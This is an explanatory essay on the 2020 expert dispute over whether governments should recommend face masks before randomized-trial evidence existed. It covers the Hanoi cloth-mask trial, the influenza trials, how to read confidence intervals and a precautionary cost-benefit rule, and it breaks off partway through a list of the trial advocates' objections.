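# Randomized-trial evidence and the 2020 dispute over recommending face masks: what it shows about emergencies and AI risk

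## What the dispute was about

In the spring of 2020, health experts disagreed publicly over whether governments should advise everyone to wear a face mask against COVID-19. No one had yet tested masks against the new disease in a randomized trial, the kind of study medical researchers trust most to show whether a measure works. Some experts wanted better evidence before the advice changed. Others thought governments should act at once because masks were cheap and the danger was great. People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence face a similar question about how much proof to demand before acting against a harm that may be very large.

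### March and April 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March. The virus, SARS-CoV-2, was new to humans, so hardly anyone was immune, and doctors had no vaccine or known treatment. It was also hard to contain, because people shed the most virus early in the illness, sometimes before they felt ill. *Covid-19*, an editorial in the medical journal *The BMJ* (Javid, Weekes and Matheson, 2020), cited models in which 40 to 80% of transmission came from people without symptoms. Telling the sick to stay at home could not prevent those infections, but having everyone wear a mask might.

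But hospitals were short of masks, and officials feared that the public would buy up those that nurses and doctors needed. Mask-wearing habits also differed from place to place. A Cambridge researcher who grew up in Hong Kong wrote that people there treated anyone without a mask as the odd one out, while in Britain a mask drew attention as a sign of fear (So, 2020).

Official advice was similarly divided. In late March, Laestadius, Wang and colleagues compared the websites of health agencies in 25 countries and regions with many cases (*Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public*, 2020). Nine agencies recommended masks in public or in poorly ventilated places, and sixteen recommended against them. Austria, which had changed its advice on 30 March, was the only one of the nine outside Asia and the Middle East. Singapore was among the sixteen, contrary to the regional pattern.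 Within days, the United States and Canada also reversed their advice. Van der Linden and Savoie described these changes as among the most significant policy reversals of the pandemic up to that point (*Does Collective Interest or Self-Interest Motivate Mask Usage*, 2020).

Normally researchers would have settled the matter with trials. "But we just didn't have time for that," the epidemiologist Kate Grabowski said in Nature's *Face masks* (2020).

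### The two camps

Several researchers, called the trial advocates here, wanted trial evidence, or at least a serious effort to gather it, before governments told whole populations to cover their faces. They included Tom Jefferson, an epidemiologist who had co-written an early systematic review of physical measures against respiratory viruses, and Carl Heneghan, who directed the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford. Evidence-based medicine is a movement, named in the early 1990s, that ties medical decisions to systematically appraised research and ranks randomized trials as the best evidence of whether an intervention works. Three other trial advocates set out their case for caution with Esmée Hanna in *Science, society, and policy in the face of uncertainty* (2020): Graham Martin, who studied health care at Cambridge; Robert Dingwall, a sociologist who sat on a British government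 advisory group on respiratory viruses; and Margaret McCartney, a family doctor in Glasgow.

The mask advocates wanted governments to act on the evidence already available. Their most prominent voice was Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who had written a best-selling textbook on evidence-based medicine. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist at the University of San Francisco, came to the subject while looking for a case study for his students. By mid-May he and about a hundred other academics were asking every US governor to require cloth masks in public places, as Howard (2020) recounted in *The science of masks is simple, and I'm one of 100 experts*. Babak Javid, who led a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was first author of the *BMJ* editorial.

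The two sides agreed on more than their labels suggest. In *Act Now, Wait for Perfect Evidence Later* (2020), a Rainforest Journalism Fund profile of Greenhalgh, she called controlled studies essential for vaccines, which, unlike masks, can have dangerous downsides. McCartney accepted that officials had to rely on best guesses in the first weeks, but in *We need better evidence on non-drug interventions for covid-19* (2020) she complained that so few people used the following months to test those guesses.

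The two camps also did not disagree much about the state of the trials. Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, urged governments to recommend masks while calling the evidence on them "sparse and contested". Jefferson and Heneghan (2020), in *COVID 19*, a commentary of 17 April, wrote "we do not know" about whether people out walking or shopping should wear masks. Martin and colleagues conceded that their argument rested on an absence of evidence and that they could not show that masks failed or did harm. By late May Greenhalgh (2020), in *Face coverings for the lay public*, a reply published on the website of Heneghan's centre, concluded that the two sides agreed on what the evidence was but interpreted it differently.

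That was a little too generous, because Greenhalgh (2020) had rejected the word "weak" in a longer rebuttal, *Face coverings for the public*, published the day before. She argued that no randomized trial had tested whether masks worn by the public protect other people in the community, so trials of other questions could not count as weak evidence on that point, while laboratory work, case studies and comparisons between countries did count. The epidemiologists Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2021) similarly noted in *Arguments about face masks and Covid-19 reflect broader methodologic debates* that people who said there was "no scientific evidence" for masks meant that there were no randomized trials. So the camps agreed that trials were few and inconclusive, but disagreed about how much other kinds of study were worth and what a government should do in the meantime.

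### How to read a mask trial

Suppose 2,000 commuters volunteer for a randomized trial, in which researchers pick 1,000 of them by chance to wear masks for a month while the other 1,000 do not. Both groups will have roughly the same mix of careful and careless people, and of young and old, so a later difference in infections probably comes from the masks. In an observational study, people choose for themselves whether to wear masks, and those who do may also be the ones who avoid crowded trains.

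At the end of the month, 50 people in the unmasked group and 40 in the masked group have caught the virus. The risks are 5% and 4%. The relative risk is the masked group's risk divided by the unmasked group's, which is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference. In April 2020, the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, published an expert comment explaining that with a reduction of this size, for every five exposed people who got infected without masks, four would have been infected with them.

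Luck alone could produce a gap of ten infections, though. The confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For the commuters, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 1.20, which means masks may have cut infections almost in half or raised them by a fifth. The trial therefore doesn't show whether masks work.

A larger trial, with 20,000 commuters and the same infection rates, would narrow the interval to between 0.70 and 0.91, which excludes 1. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If masks cut infections by a fifth, the smaller trial would detect the reduction about one time in five, and the larger one more than nine times in ten.

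A systematic review is another way to get more data. Reviewers search for every study on a question by rules they state in advance, judge the quality of each, and often pool the results. Pooling ten trials like the small one, each with 2,000 commuters and the same result, would give the narrower interval, 0.70 to 0.91. Pooling works this way only if the trials tested similar measures on similar people, and the real mask trials did not. They involved households, student residences, pilgrims and hospital staff, mostly during ordinary influenza seasons.

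The actual figures from early 2020 resemble those from the small commuter trial. Greenhalgh and colleagues reported a review that pooled ten randomized trials of masks against influenza and found a relative risk of 0.78, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.20. Another review, *Face Mask Use in the Community for Reducing the Spread of COVID-19*, covered studies up to 22 April 2020. It pooled three trials with 4,017 participants and found an odds ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.05. An odds ratio is close to a relative risk when infections are uncommon. In both reviews the best single estimate favors masks, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Someone who has to decide within days may go by the estimate, even though the interval would not satisfy someone who wants proof.

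### Which mask, and whom it protects

In the dispute, "mask" could mean a respirator, a surgical mask or a cloth mask. A respirator, sold as N95 in the United States and FFP2 or FFP3 in Europe, seals against the face and filters out very small particles. But wearers need a fit test, which is one reason Laestadius and colleagues thought respirators unsuitable for the general public. A surgical mask fits more loosely. A cloth mask may be sewn cotton or a folded T-shirt.

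The shortage left the public with cloth masks, the kind researchers knew least about. Javid and colleagues cited data suggesting that cloth masks were only about 15% less effective than surgical masks at blocking the particles a wearer gives off, and five times more effective than no mask, but they admitted that good evidence was lacking. Greenhalgh and colleagues knew of no trial of cloth masks in the general public.

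A mask can protect the wearer from other people's virus, and it can also protect other people from an infected wearer, which specialists call source control. Howard explained why a crude cloth mask might work well as source control but protect the wearer badly. Droplets leave the mouth large and wet, then dry within moments into particles so small that cloth has trouble catching them. In the damp air behind a mask, drying takes nearly a hundred times as long, so the droplets are still big enough for the cloth to stop when they reach it. The argument assumes that large droplets cause most of the spread, as Howard then believed. It is weaker to the extent that the virus travels in fine particles from the start.

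Trials that count infections only among mask wearers can miss the benefit of source control. Suppose masks did nothing for the wearer but halved the amount of virus that infected wearers passed on. In the commuter trial, the two groups were scattered across the same city, so masked and unmasked people would breathe the same air and catch the virus at the same rate. The relative risk would be near 1 despite the large benefit. *An evidence review of face masks against COVID-19* (Howard, Huang and colleagues, 2021) described this as a common source of confusion, since most trials counted infections among mask wearers, which were the easiest to count. To find the benefit to others, researchers have to look at the wearers' contacts, or assign whole villages or schools to masks and compare them with others without masks.

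### Four questions under one heading

Much of the quarrel came from people answering one question and drawing conclusions about another. At least four were in play:

1. Does a mask block particles?
2. Does wearing one lower the risk of infection?
3. Does advising people to wear masks lower infection in a population?
4. Should a government advise masks, or compel people to wear them?

Both sides favored arguments that could mislead. In February the US surgeon general told the public that masks would not stop them from catching the virus. That claim concerned protection for the wearer and ignored source control, which is the use of masks to keep wearers from infecting others. Howard described a laser experiment in which a simple cloth cover stopped nearly all the droplets from a person talking. He added that people without symptoms spread the virus and concluded, "We should all wear masks."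 He had further evidence, but going from a laboratory result to an instruction for everyone requires a large inference.

Laboratory studies generally found that masks block a good share of particles, with wide differences between materials. Even among surgical masks, the laboratory studies in *Face Mask Use in the Community for Reducing the Spread of COVID-19* gave filtration figures from 45 to 97%. Whether wearing a mask prevents infection also depends on factors such as how the virus travels, how well the mask fits, and whether the wearer takes it off to eat with the same people an hour later, so only studies that count infections can settle that question.

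Most randomized trials of masks among the public tested advice to wear masks, which people can ignore, as a group of reviewers pointed out in Naked Capitalism's *Masks Work, Our Comprehensive Review Has Found*. In an Australian household trial from 2009, fewer than half of the participants wore their masks most of the time. Martin and colleagues noted that the trial found no effect when the researchers compared everyone as assigned, whether or not they had worn the masks. Greenhalgh and colleagues wrote that the same trial showed a benefit. According to Howard and colleagues, the estimated protection was above 80% among people who reported wearing their masks as told. Comparing everyone as assigned tests the effect of the advice. Looking only at people who reported following it comes closer to testing the effect of wearing a mask, but the result is less secure, because those people may be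 careful in other ways and random assignment no longer keeps the groups alike.

Small effects can also compound across a population, which a trial that follows individuals for a few weeks cannot show. Epidemiologists describe spread by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. If 1,000 people are infected and R is 1.1, the tenth round of transmission brings about 2,600 new infections. If R is a fifth lower, at 0.88, the tenth round brings about 280.

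Even firm evidence on whether masks prevent infection would not settle whether a government should recommend them. Jefferson and Heneghan (2020), in *Masking lack of evidence with politics*, cited a calculation by Norway's Institute of Public Health for a time when few people there had the virus. If masks cut the risk of infection by 40%, a generous assumption compared with the trial results, 200,000 people would have to wear one to prevent one new infection per week. With so few infections to prevent, a government could accept that masks work and still not recommend them. It could also recommend them despite doubts about the evidence if hospitals were filling up.

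## Why trial advocates said the evidence was not good enough

For most of the history of medicine, doctors used treatments before anyone had shown that they worked. A government that recommends masks before anyone has shown that they work is doing the same thing. Jefferson and Heneghan belonged to a movement that formed to change that practice in medicine.

### How medicine came to rank evidence

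In the early 1990s, some doctors trained in epidemiology objected to their colleagues choosing treatments by reasoning from how the body works and from cases they had seen. They wanted doctors to rely on randomized trials instead. Greenhalgh (2021), in *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, recalled that the idea looked heretical at first but quickly became the new orthodoxy. Its supporters worried most about bias, meaning anything that pushes a study's result away from the truth in a consistent direction, and they valued trials because random assignment guards against it.

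The movement ranked types of study accordingly. The usual version of this hierarchy of evidence puts systematic reviews of randomized trials at the top, followed by single trials, observational studies and reports of individual cases, with expert opinion and reasoning from mechanism at the bottom.

Many guideline panels now use a more flexible system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, the panel rates its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then takes off levels for five kinds of weakness:

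- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with one another
- results so imprecise that they fit very different effects
- evidence about the wrong people, measure or disease
- signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished

Observational evidence can also gain levels, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

Under GRADE, mask trials would have had little advantage over observational studies in early 2020. The influenza trials would start at high certainty, lose one level for imprecision, and probably lose another because they studied a different virus. That would leave them at low certainty, where observational studies start. GRADE also rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, and a panel may strongly recommend a measure on low-certainty evidence when lives are in danger. Officials could therefore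 have recommended masks under GRADE. Trial advocates were also cautious because plausible treatments had failed before, sometimes badly.

A standard example is CAST, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After a heart attack many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing two drugs that suppressed the extra beats, encainide and flecainide, in the hope of preventing sudden deaths. The CAST researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats had already responded to drug treatment. They assigned 755 of them to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that over an average of ten months, 63 people (8.3%) died on the drugs and 26 (3.5%) died on the placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

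The drugs affected the heartbeat as doctors expected, but they also killed some patients. Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice, since some heart patients die whatever they take. The trial advocates saw a similar gap in the case for masks, because a cloth that stops droplets in a laboratory might not prevent infections among people who wear it on a bus.

CAST proves that such a gap can hide a disaster, but not how often this happens. A drug that alters the heart's electrical signals can also kill in more ways than a cloth mask can. Greenhalgh accepted that regulators were right to demand trials of drugs and vaccines, whose side effects might be worse than the disease, but argued that the same caution made little sense for masks because the risk of serious harm was extremely low. To answer that, the trial advocates needed evidence that masks in particular could do harm,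 and one trial seemed to provide it.

### The Hanoi trial of cloth masks

*A cluster randomised trial of cloth masks compared with medical masks* (MacIntyre, Seale and colleagues, 2015) reported the first randomized trial of cloth masks, which was still the only one five years later. *Should cloth masks be used by the general public for preventing transmission* (Siegfried, Rees and colleagues, 2020), a rapid review dated 31 March 2020, found no trial outside hospitals that had compared cloth masks with medical masks or with no covering.

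The trial included 1,607 doctors and nurses at 14 hospitals in Hanoi in March 2011. The researchers randomly assigned whole wards to three groups. Staff in one group received two medical masks for each shift. Staff in another received five two-layer cotton masks to last four weeks and washed them with soap and water after work. The control group followed its usual practice.

| Outcome | Medical masks (580 people) | Cloth masks (569 people) | Usual practice (458 people) |
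|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness | 1 (0.2%) | 13 (2.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| Clinical respiratory illness | 28 (4.8%) | 43 (7.6%) | 32 (7.0%) |
| Virus confirmed in a laboratory | 19 (3.3%) | 31 (5.4%) | 18 (3.9%) |

People usually quote the first row, which shows that influenza-like illness, defined as a fever plus one respiratory symptom, was 13 times as common with cloth masks as with medical masks. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.74 to 100.97, because the medical-mask group had only one case. A second case in that group would have halved the ratio. For laboratory-confirmed infections, which depend less on judgment, the relative risk was 1.66, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.91.

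The researchers' university announced the results under the headline "Cloth masks – dangerous to your health?" (UNSW's *Cloth masks*). In July 2020 Jefferson and Heneghan wrote that influenza-like illness was over three times higher in the cloth-mask group than with "no masks". Their figure came from the comparison with the control group, which gave a relative risk of 3.49 with an interval from 1.00 to 12.17.

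But almost everyone in the control group wore a mask. Of its 458 members, 170 wore medical masks, 38 wore cloth masks, 245 used both kinds, 3 wore respirators and only 2 wore none. Jefferson and Heneghan gave these figures themselves, the last two in a footnote, and added that the result might reflect harm from cloth masks or benefit from medical ones. Their description "no masks" was still wrong, and it changed the meaning of the result, since a reader would take it as proof that people were better off without a mask. Others made the same mistake. *Facemask Alternatives in Veterinary Medicine*, an article on coping with the shortage, said the researchers had concluded that cloth was worse than nothing, and then explained that the trial had no group without masks. Martin and colleagues, who also cited the trial as a reason for caution, described the control group correctly.

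MacIntyre and colleagues suspected that the cloth masks had caused infections, perhaps by staying damp and retaining virus. They acknowledged that their design could not show whether cloth masks did harm or medical masks gave protection, but they argued that protection alone was an unlikely explanation. To account for the whole difference in influenza-like illness, medical masks would have had to prevent 92% of it. Two earlier trials in Beijing had found no benefit from medical masks, and in laboratory tests 44% of particles passed through the medical masks used in Hanoi.

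They also pointed to a group of Beijing hospital staff without masks, 3.1% of whom had a confirmed virus, compared with 5.4% of the cloth-mask group in Hanoi. This comparison is much weaker than a randomized one because the groups came from different cities and seasons, and rates varied a great deal between the trials. Among people assigned to medical masks, clinical respiratory illness ranged from 4.8% in Hanoi to 17.1% in one of the Beijing trials. The Beijing group without masks was also not randomly assigned. According to *Cost-effectiveness analysis of N95 respirators and medical masks to protect healthcare workers*, the researchers recruited it from hospitals where staff already seldom wore masks. The claim that cloth masks are worse than nothing therefore depends on observational evidence, which the trial advocates told everyone else to distrust.

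A later analysis of the Hanoi data suggested that the problem was how the masks were washed. Staff who washed their cloth masks by hand had twice the infection risk of those who used the hospital laundry, according to *Do cloth masks work* (2020), a press release from the Kirby Institute, MacIntyre's institute. This comparison was also observational, and only 22 of the 569 people in the cloth-mask group had relied on the laundry alone. By then MacIntyre favored masks for everyone. In *Cloth masks should be washed appropriately everyday* (2020), she advised the public to own at least two so that one was always clean.

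The trial gives hospitals good reason to prefer medical masks to cotton ones like those it tested, which let through 97% of test particles. It is a poor guide to whether shoppers should wear cloth masks or no mask, because the participants had contact with an average of 36 patients a day and the researchers counted infections only among the wearers. The trial therefore did not measure source control, meaning whether masks keep wearers from infecting others.

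### The influenza trials

Most of the other trials tested medical masks against influenza. Xiao, Shiu and colleagues (2020), in *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, searched for every randomized trial of masks outside health care that had counted laboratory-confirmed influenza, and found ten. Seven took place in households, two in university residences and one among Australian pilgrims to Mecca. In five of the household trials both the sick person and the family wore masks, in one only the family did, and in one only the sick person did. None of the seven found a significant reduction in infections. The reviewers judged that most of the ten trials were too small, and in some, many participants did not wear their masks as asked.

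Xiao and colleagues' pooled relative risk, which both camps quoted in 2020, was 0.78, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.20. It must come from fewer than ten trials, although people often described it as the result of all ten. Adding trials narrows the interval under the pooling method they used, yet the trials that combined masks with hand washing already had a much narrower interval on their own, from 0.73 to 1.13, with a relative risk of 0.91. The 0.78 therefore appears to cover only the comparisons of masks alone. Evidence Aid's summary of the review, *Non-pharmaceutical measures for pandemic influenza in non-healthcare settings* (2020), counted seven trials of those. The most encouraging figure came from the two university residences, where masks plus hand washing gave a relative risk of 0.48, but its interval, from 0.21 to 1.08, still included no effect.

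Jefferson and Heneghan's count differed because it included trials of health workers and trials that compared one type of mask with another. They found six trials with 4,147 participants in 2010 and twelve with 13,259 by 2020. The trial researchers had defined and reported outcomes in seven different ways, which made the results hard to combine. Jefferson and Heneghan doubted that any of the results applied to the new coronavirus, and added that none of the twelve trials had taken place during a pandemic.

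*Assessing the State of Knowledge Regarding the Effectiveness of Interventions*, a review of pandemic influenza measures, did describe a trial of masks and hand washing during a pandemic. That trial adds little evidence, because it had only 149 participants and its relative risk for confirmed influenza was 0.64, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.29.

### "No significant effect" and no effect

Jefferson and Heneghan concluded from this record that the trials showed "masks alone have no significant effect" on the spread of influenza or similar illnesses. In statistics, "no significant effect" means only that the confidence interval includes 1, but readers can easily take it to mean that masks do nothing. Xiao and colleagues moved from the first meaning to the second within one article. They wrote in the abstract that the trials "did not support a substantial effect", and in a table that the trials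 suggested masks do not have a substantial effect.

The numbers do not justify that step. An interval from 0.51 to 1.20 is compatible with anything from a 49% reduction in influenza to a 20% increase, and values near 0.78 fit the data best. In terms of ratios, 0.78 is halfway between 0.61 (a 39% reduction) and 1 (no effect), so the trials are no better evidence that masks are useless than that they reduce influenza by 39%.

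The interval is so wide that the pooled trials could easily have missed a useful effect. If masks cut influenza by a fifth, which would matter a great deal in an epidemic, pooled trials this imprecise would give a statistically significant result only about one time in six. Masks would have to cut infections by about 46% for the chance of a significant result to reach four in five.

Greenhalgh and colleagues answered the trial advocates by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This is right about small trials but not in general, because a failed search is evidence to the extent that it would have succeeded had the thing been there. If someone searches a small room carefully for a dog and finds none, there is probably no dog. Trials with hundreds of thousands of participants and an interval from 0.97 to 1.03 would have been strong evidence that masks do next to nothing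 against influenza in those settings. The trials before 2020 were far smaller and less precise, but they do count against a very large effect, such as an 80% reduction, at least for influenza and for people who wore masks as irregularly as the participants did.

Martin and colleagues pointed out that researchers had collected little information on the possible harms of masks, such as headaches, skin trouble and distress, and warned against treating that lack of information as proof of safety. The Hanoi researchers did ask about harms, and about two in five mask wearers reported some problem, most often general discomfort. These problems were far less serious than the harm in CAST, but they were enough to show that people who called masks harmless had not looked very hard for harms either.

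Based on the numbers alone, the trial advocates could fairly say that nobody had shown that masks worked. The trials had not shown that masks failed either, and when the advocates wrote carefully, they did not claim otherwise.

### Ten years without the large trials

Trial advocates' best argument was about why there was so little good evidence. In *Non-pharmaceutical public health interventions for pandemic influenza*, Aledort, Lurie and colleagues (2007) noted that the most thorough reviews had found the evidence for non-drug measures generally poor, and they combined it with expert opinion to make recommendations. Jefferson and Heneghan wrote that when the 2009 swine flu pandemic ended in 2010, it was already clear from the six existing trials that more were urgently needed. Jefferson and Heneghan wanted large trials under everyday conditions.

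Jefferson and Heneghan counted six more trials published over the next ten years, five among health workers and one among pilgrims. Xiao and colleagues also listed trials from that decade in student residences and in households in Bangkok and Berlin, but they judged most of the trials in their review too small. The twelve trials that Jefferson and Heneghan counted had fewer participants in total than the larger commuter trial in the earlier example. Influenza returns every winter, and governments could have learned much of what they wanted to know in March 2020 from a large trial in any of those winters. The advocates could reasonably say that scientists and governments had caused the lack of evidence that officials now gave as their reason for acting without proof.

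The crisis did little to correct this. In July 2020 Jefferson and Heneghan found nine mask trials in a register of COVID-19 studies. Five planned to enroll 80 people or fewer, to study questions such as how a mask fits or how it affects exercise. Only two were designed to test whether masks prevent illness among the public: a Danish trial with 6,000 participants and one in Guinea-Bissau, planned for 66,000, that had not yet begun recruiting.

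The trial advocates also feared that early advice would make it harder to run the trials that had not yet been done. While nobody knows whether masks help, a researcher can fairly ask half of the volunteers to go without. Once the government has told everyone to wear a mask, asking this looks like withholding protection, and an ethics board may refuse to allow it. Volunteers in the comparison group may also wear masks anyway, which hides any difference between the groups. Officials who have publicly recommended masks have little to gain from a study that might prove them wrong.

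This had already happened in hospitals, where masks were customary and researchers could no longer make the simplest comparison, between people with masks and people without. The Hanoi trial had no group without masks because the ethics board considered it wrong to ask staff to go without. The researchers in the first Beijing trial also thought it unethical to assign wards to no masks. In another Beijing trial, which tested whether masks on sick people protect those around them, 43 of the 122 patients in the comparison group wore masks anyway (MacIntyre, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *Cluster randomised controlled trial to examine medical mask use as source control*).

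Martin and colleagues wrote that imposing a mask policy on uncertain evidence would sacrifice "an outstanding opportunity to improve the evidence base". They recalled that during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, researchers completed no randomized trial of a drug treatment and identified no new therapy, which left doctors with avoidable uncertainty. They also thought that a government would find it hard to revise a mandate already in force, even if later evidence went against it.

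The history supports the complaint about missing research more than it supports delaying the advice. Throughout the 2010s most Western governments did not tell the public to wear masks, so researchers there could have asked people to go without, yet the large trials still did not happen. Holding back advice keeps a trial possible, but someone still has to pay for it and run it. Some trials also remain possible after the advice is given. A government could recommend masks everywhere, choose at random which towns receive free masks and a campaign first, and then compare infections. Martin and colleagues suggested a similar comparison, without random assignment, between places that supplied and promoted masks in different ways. Officials would have had to plan such a comparison before the masks went out, and in the spring of 2020 few were planning that far ahead.

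## The precautionary argument and the dispute over its costs

In an article published in *The BMJ* on 9 April 2020, Greenhalgh and colleagues based their case for recommending masks on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. Trial advocates spent much of the spring attacking the article.

### The argument of April 2020

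The argument has four premises:

1. The harm is grave and growing. Deaths were rising steeply, and health systems were under strain.
2. Masks may well reduce the harm. No trial had shown it, but several kinds of indirect evidence pointed that way.
3. Masks cost little. People had "little to lose and potentially something to gain".
4. Proof from trials would come too late.

Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded that governments should encourage people to wear masks in places such as shops and buses, and at home, particularly if they had symptoms. They did not argue for forcing people to wear masks.

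Few experts disputed the first premise that April. The second rests on a combination of findings. In experiments the virus stayed viable in the air for several hours, and surgical masks seemed to block such airborne particles. People could infect others up to two and a half days before they felt ill, and perhaps half of all infections came from people at that stage. In the linked editorial, Javid and colleagues added an experiment in which masks halved the spread of tuberculosis from people to guinea pigs. They also cited a model of an influenza pandemic in which masks only 20% effective prevented a substantial number of cases.

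The evidence from whole populations was weaker. A study from Hong Kong suggested that masks and distancing together helped contain the virus, but it could not separate their effects, so its result is compatible with masks doing nothing. Greenhalgh and colleagues also mentioned a choir practice after which 45 of 60 singers fell ill. That shows how easily the virus spreads in a room full of singers, but not that masks would have stopped it. In her May rebuttal, Greenhalgh added the case of a man who flew from China to Toronto in a mask and infected nobody on board, though many infected people pass the virus to no one anyway. She also compared Austria with the Czech Republic. Both countries introduced distancing on the same day, but the Czechs also made masks compulsory at once, and their new infections fell faster. She noted that changes in Austrian testing might explain the difference.

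Greenhalgh also cited a model in which masks that block 60% of transmission, worn by 60% of people, reduce the reproduction number (R) from 2.4 to below 1. If masks only keep wearers from infecting others (source control), which was the effect she stressed, they would cut transmission by 36% and leave R at about 1.5. R drops just below 1 only if masks also protect the wearer equally well (2.4 × 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.98), which is a much stronger claim.

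Greenhalgh and colleagues explained the disappointing influenza trials by questioning their external validity, meaning how far a result found in one setting holds in another. They argued that volunteers in flu studies often left their masks off, but that people who feared for their lives in a pandemic would wear them more carefully. This is reasonable, but the same concern about external validity applies to the favorable evidence. If we can learn little about the new virus from influenza trials, we can't learn much from experiments with guinea pigs and tuberculosis either. The indirect evidence made it likely that masks helped somewhat, but gave almost no idea how much.

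On the fourth premise, Danish researchers had registered a mask trial two days before the article came out, but its results were months away. Greenhalgh's later, more general reason for not waiting was that nobody tests mass public health measures by experiment. Governments do not choose at random which schools to close or which towns to lock down. That describes government practice fairly, though trial advocates thought this practice was what had gone wrong. The April article did call for urgent research through natural experiments, but the two hypotheses it proposed testing were that people can learn to use masks properly without dropping other precautions and that factories can quickly overcome a shortage, not that masks prevent infections.

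### Masks and parachutes

The article ended by comparing masks to parachutes, which people use without waiting for a randomized trial. The comparison comes from a 2003 satire in *The BMJ* by Gordon Smith and Jill Pell. They searched for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the most enthusiastic supporters of evidence-based medicine take part in one.

In 2018 Robert Yeh and colleagues ran the parachute trial as a joke. They randomly assigned 23 people to jump from an aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, and found no difference in deaths or major injuries. The result slightly supports Greenhalgh's argument, because it shows how a trial can miss a real effect when the people willing to join it are in no danger.

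Another 2018 paper is less helpful to her argument. Michael Hayes, Vinay Prasad and colleagues looked for medical practices that doctors had compared to parachutes in print, and found 35. Researchers had tested 22 of these practices in randomized trials, and only six of the 22 had shown a clear benefit. People probably test the more doubtful practices first, so the 13 untested ones may be more likely to work. Still, a doctor's belief that a treatment is like a parachute is poor evidence that it is.

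Masks differ greatly from parachutes. Almost everyone who jumps from a flying aircraft without a parachute dies, and almost everyone who jumps with one lives, so the effect is obvious without statistics. Most people who went shopping without a mask in April 2020 did not catch the virus that day, and most of those who caught it recovered. If masks cut infections by a fifth, no shopper or doctor could notice it from experience, and trials exist to detect effects of that size. Robling (2020), in *Variable uptake of face masks could reinforce health inequalities*, added that even parachutes need quality control and trained users, and have to reach the people who need them.

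Greenhalgh and colleagues didn't need the comparison, and an umbrella would have suited their argument better. People carry one when it might rain, without waiting for proof, because carrying it is little trouble and getting soaked is unpleasant.

### When an uncertain measure is worth its cost

The umbrella reasoning can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a measure works, *B* the value of what it achieves if it does, and *C* its cost. Then act if

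*p* × *B* > *C*.

The rule sets no minimum for *p*, so a measure that will probably fail can still be worth trying if its downsides are small enough and the possible gain is large.

Jefferson and Heneghan argued against masks by quoting a Norwegian estimate that 200,000 people would have to wear them to prevent one infection per week. This estimate is useful for testing the rule. It comes from Iversen, Vestrheim and colleagues (2020), in *Should individuals in the community without respiratory symptoms wear facemasks*, a rapid review for the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. They started from five infections per 100,000 people per week and assumed that a fifth of infectious people have no symptoms and that the rest are at home. Their figures fit a calculation that treats the five infections as symptomatic and adds one symptomless case for every four, or 1.25 per 100,000. If each symptomless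 case would cause one infection and masks prevent 40% of those infections, they prevent 0.5 per 100,000 wearers, or one per 200,000.

The number of wearers needed falls as infections rise. In August the institute said that 20,000 wearers would be enough if there were ten times as many cases, according to Medical Xpress' *Recommendations about face masks* (2020). Suppose, for illustration, that wearing a mask costs 1 pound per person per week and that preventing an infection is worth 20,000 pounds. The second figure would be about right if one infection in a hundred were fatal and preventing a death were worth 2 million pounds.

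| Infections per 100,000 people per week | Wearers needed to prevent one infection | Cost per infection prevented | Lowest probability at which masks break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | £200,000 | none |
| 50 | 20,000 | £20,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 10,000 | £10,000 | 50% |
| 500 | 2,000 | £2,000 | 10% |

In the first row, the costs of masks exceed their benefits even if masks are certain to work. In the last row, where one person in 200 catches the virus each week, masks break even at a 10% chance that they work as assumed, and their benefits exceed their costs at any higher chance. The figure of 200,000 therefore reflects Norway's low infection rate in June 2020 more than the effectiveness of masks.

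The two camps argued mostly about how well masks work. Iversen and colleagues considered reductions in risk from 6%, a pooled estimate from three trials, to 70%, close to the most favorable estimate from observational studies. That range is twelvefold, but the number of infections varies a hundredfold between the first and last rows of the table. Even at a 6% reduction, the cost per infection prevented in the last row would be about 13,000 pounds, still less than the assumed benefit.

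The Norwegian method also understates the benefit of masks because it counts only the infections they prevent directly, not the further infections those would have caused. If R is 0.8, preventing one infection eventually prevents five in total. If half of infectious people had no symptoms, instead of a fifth, the same method would give only 50,000 wearers in the first row.

The Norwegian panel reasoned much as the rule requires. In June it advised against masks for people without symptoms because the costs most probably outweighed the benefit, even if side effects were minimal. It said it would reconsider if the epidemic got worse. By mid-August infections were rising, and the institute recommended masks on crowded public transport, although the evidence on how well masks work had barely changed since June.

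These results all depend on the assumed cost of 1 pound a week. If discomfort and inconvenience raise the real cost to 5 pounds a week, the break-even probability in the last row rises from 10% to 50%. If masks make people careless enough to spread more virus, they are not worth buying at any price. The trial advocates therefore had good reason to challenge the third premise.

### The case that masks are not cheap

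Greenhalgh, annoyed by criticism on social media, had challenged her critics to write a point-by-point reply to her papers or back off. Martin, Hanna and Dingwall accepted in April. Their short letter, *Urgency and uncertainty* (2020), appeared in print on 26 May, the same day as her rebuttal. The fullest version of their reply, with McCartney as a fourth author, came out in August.

In it Martin and colleagues gave five grounds for caution:

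- There is little evidence that cloth coverings work, and even less on what harm they do.
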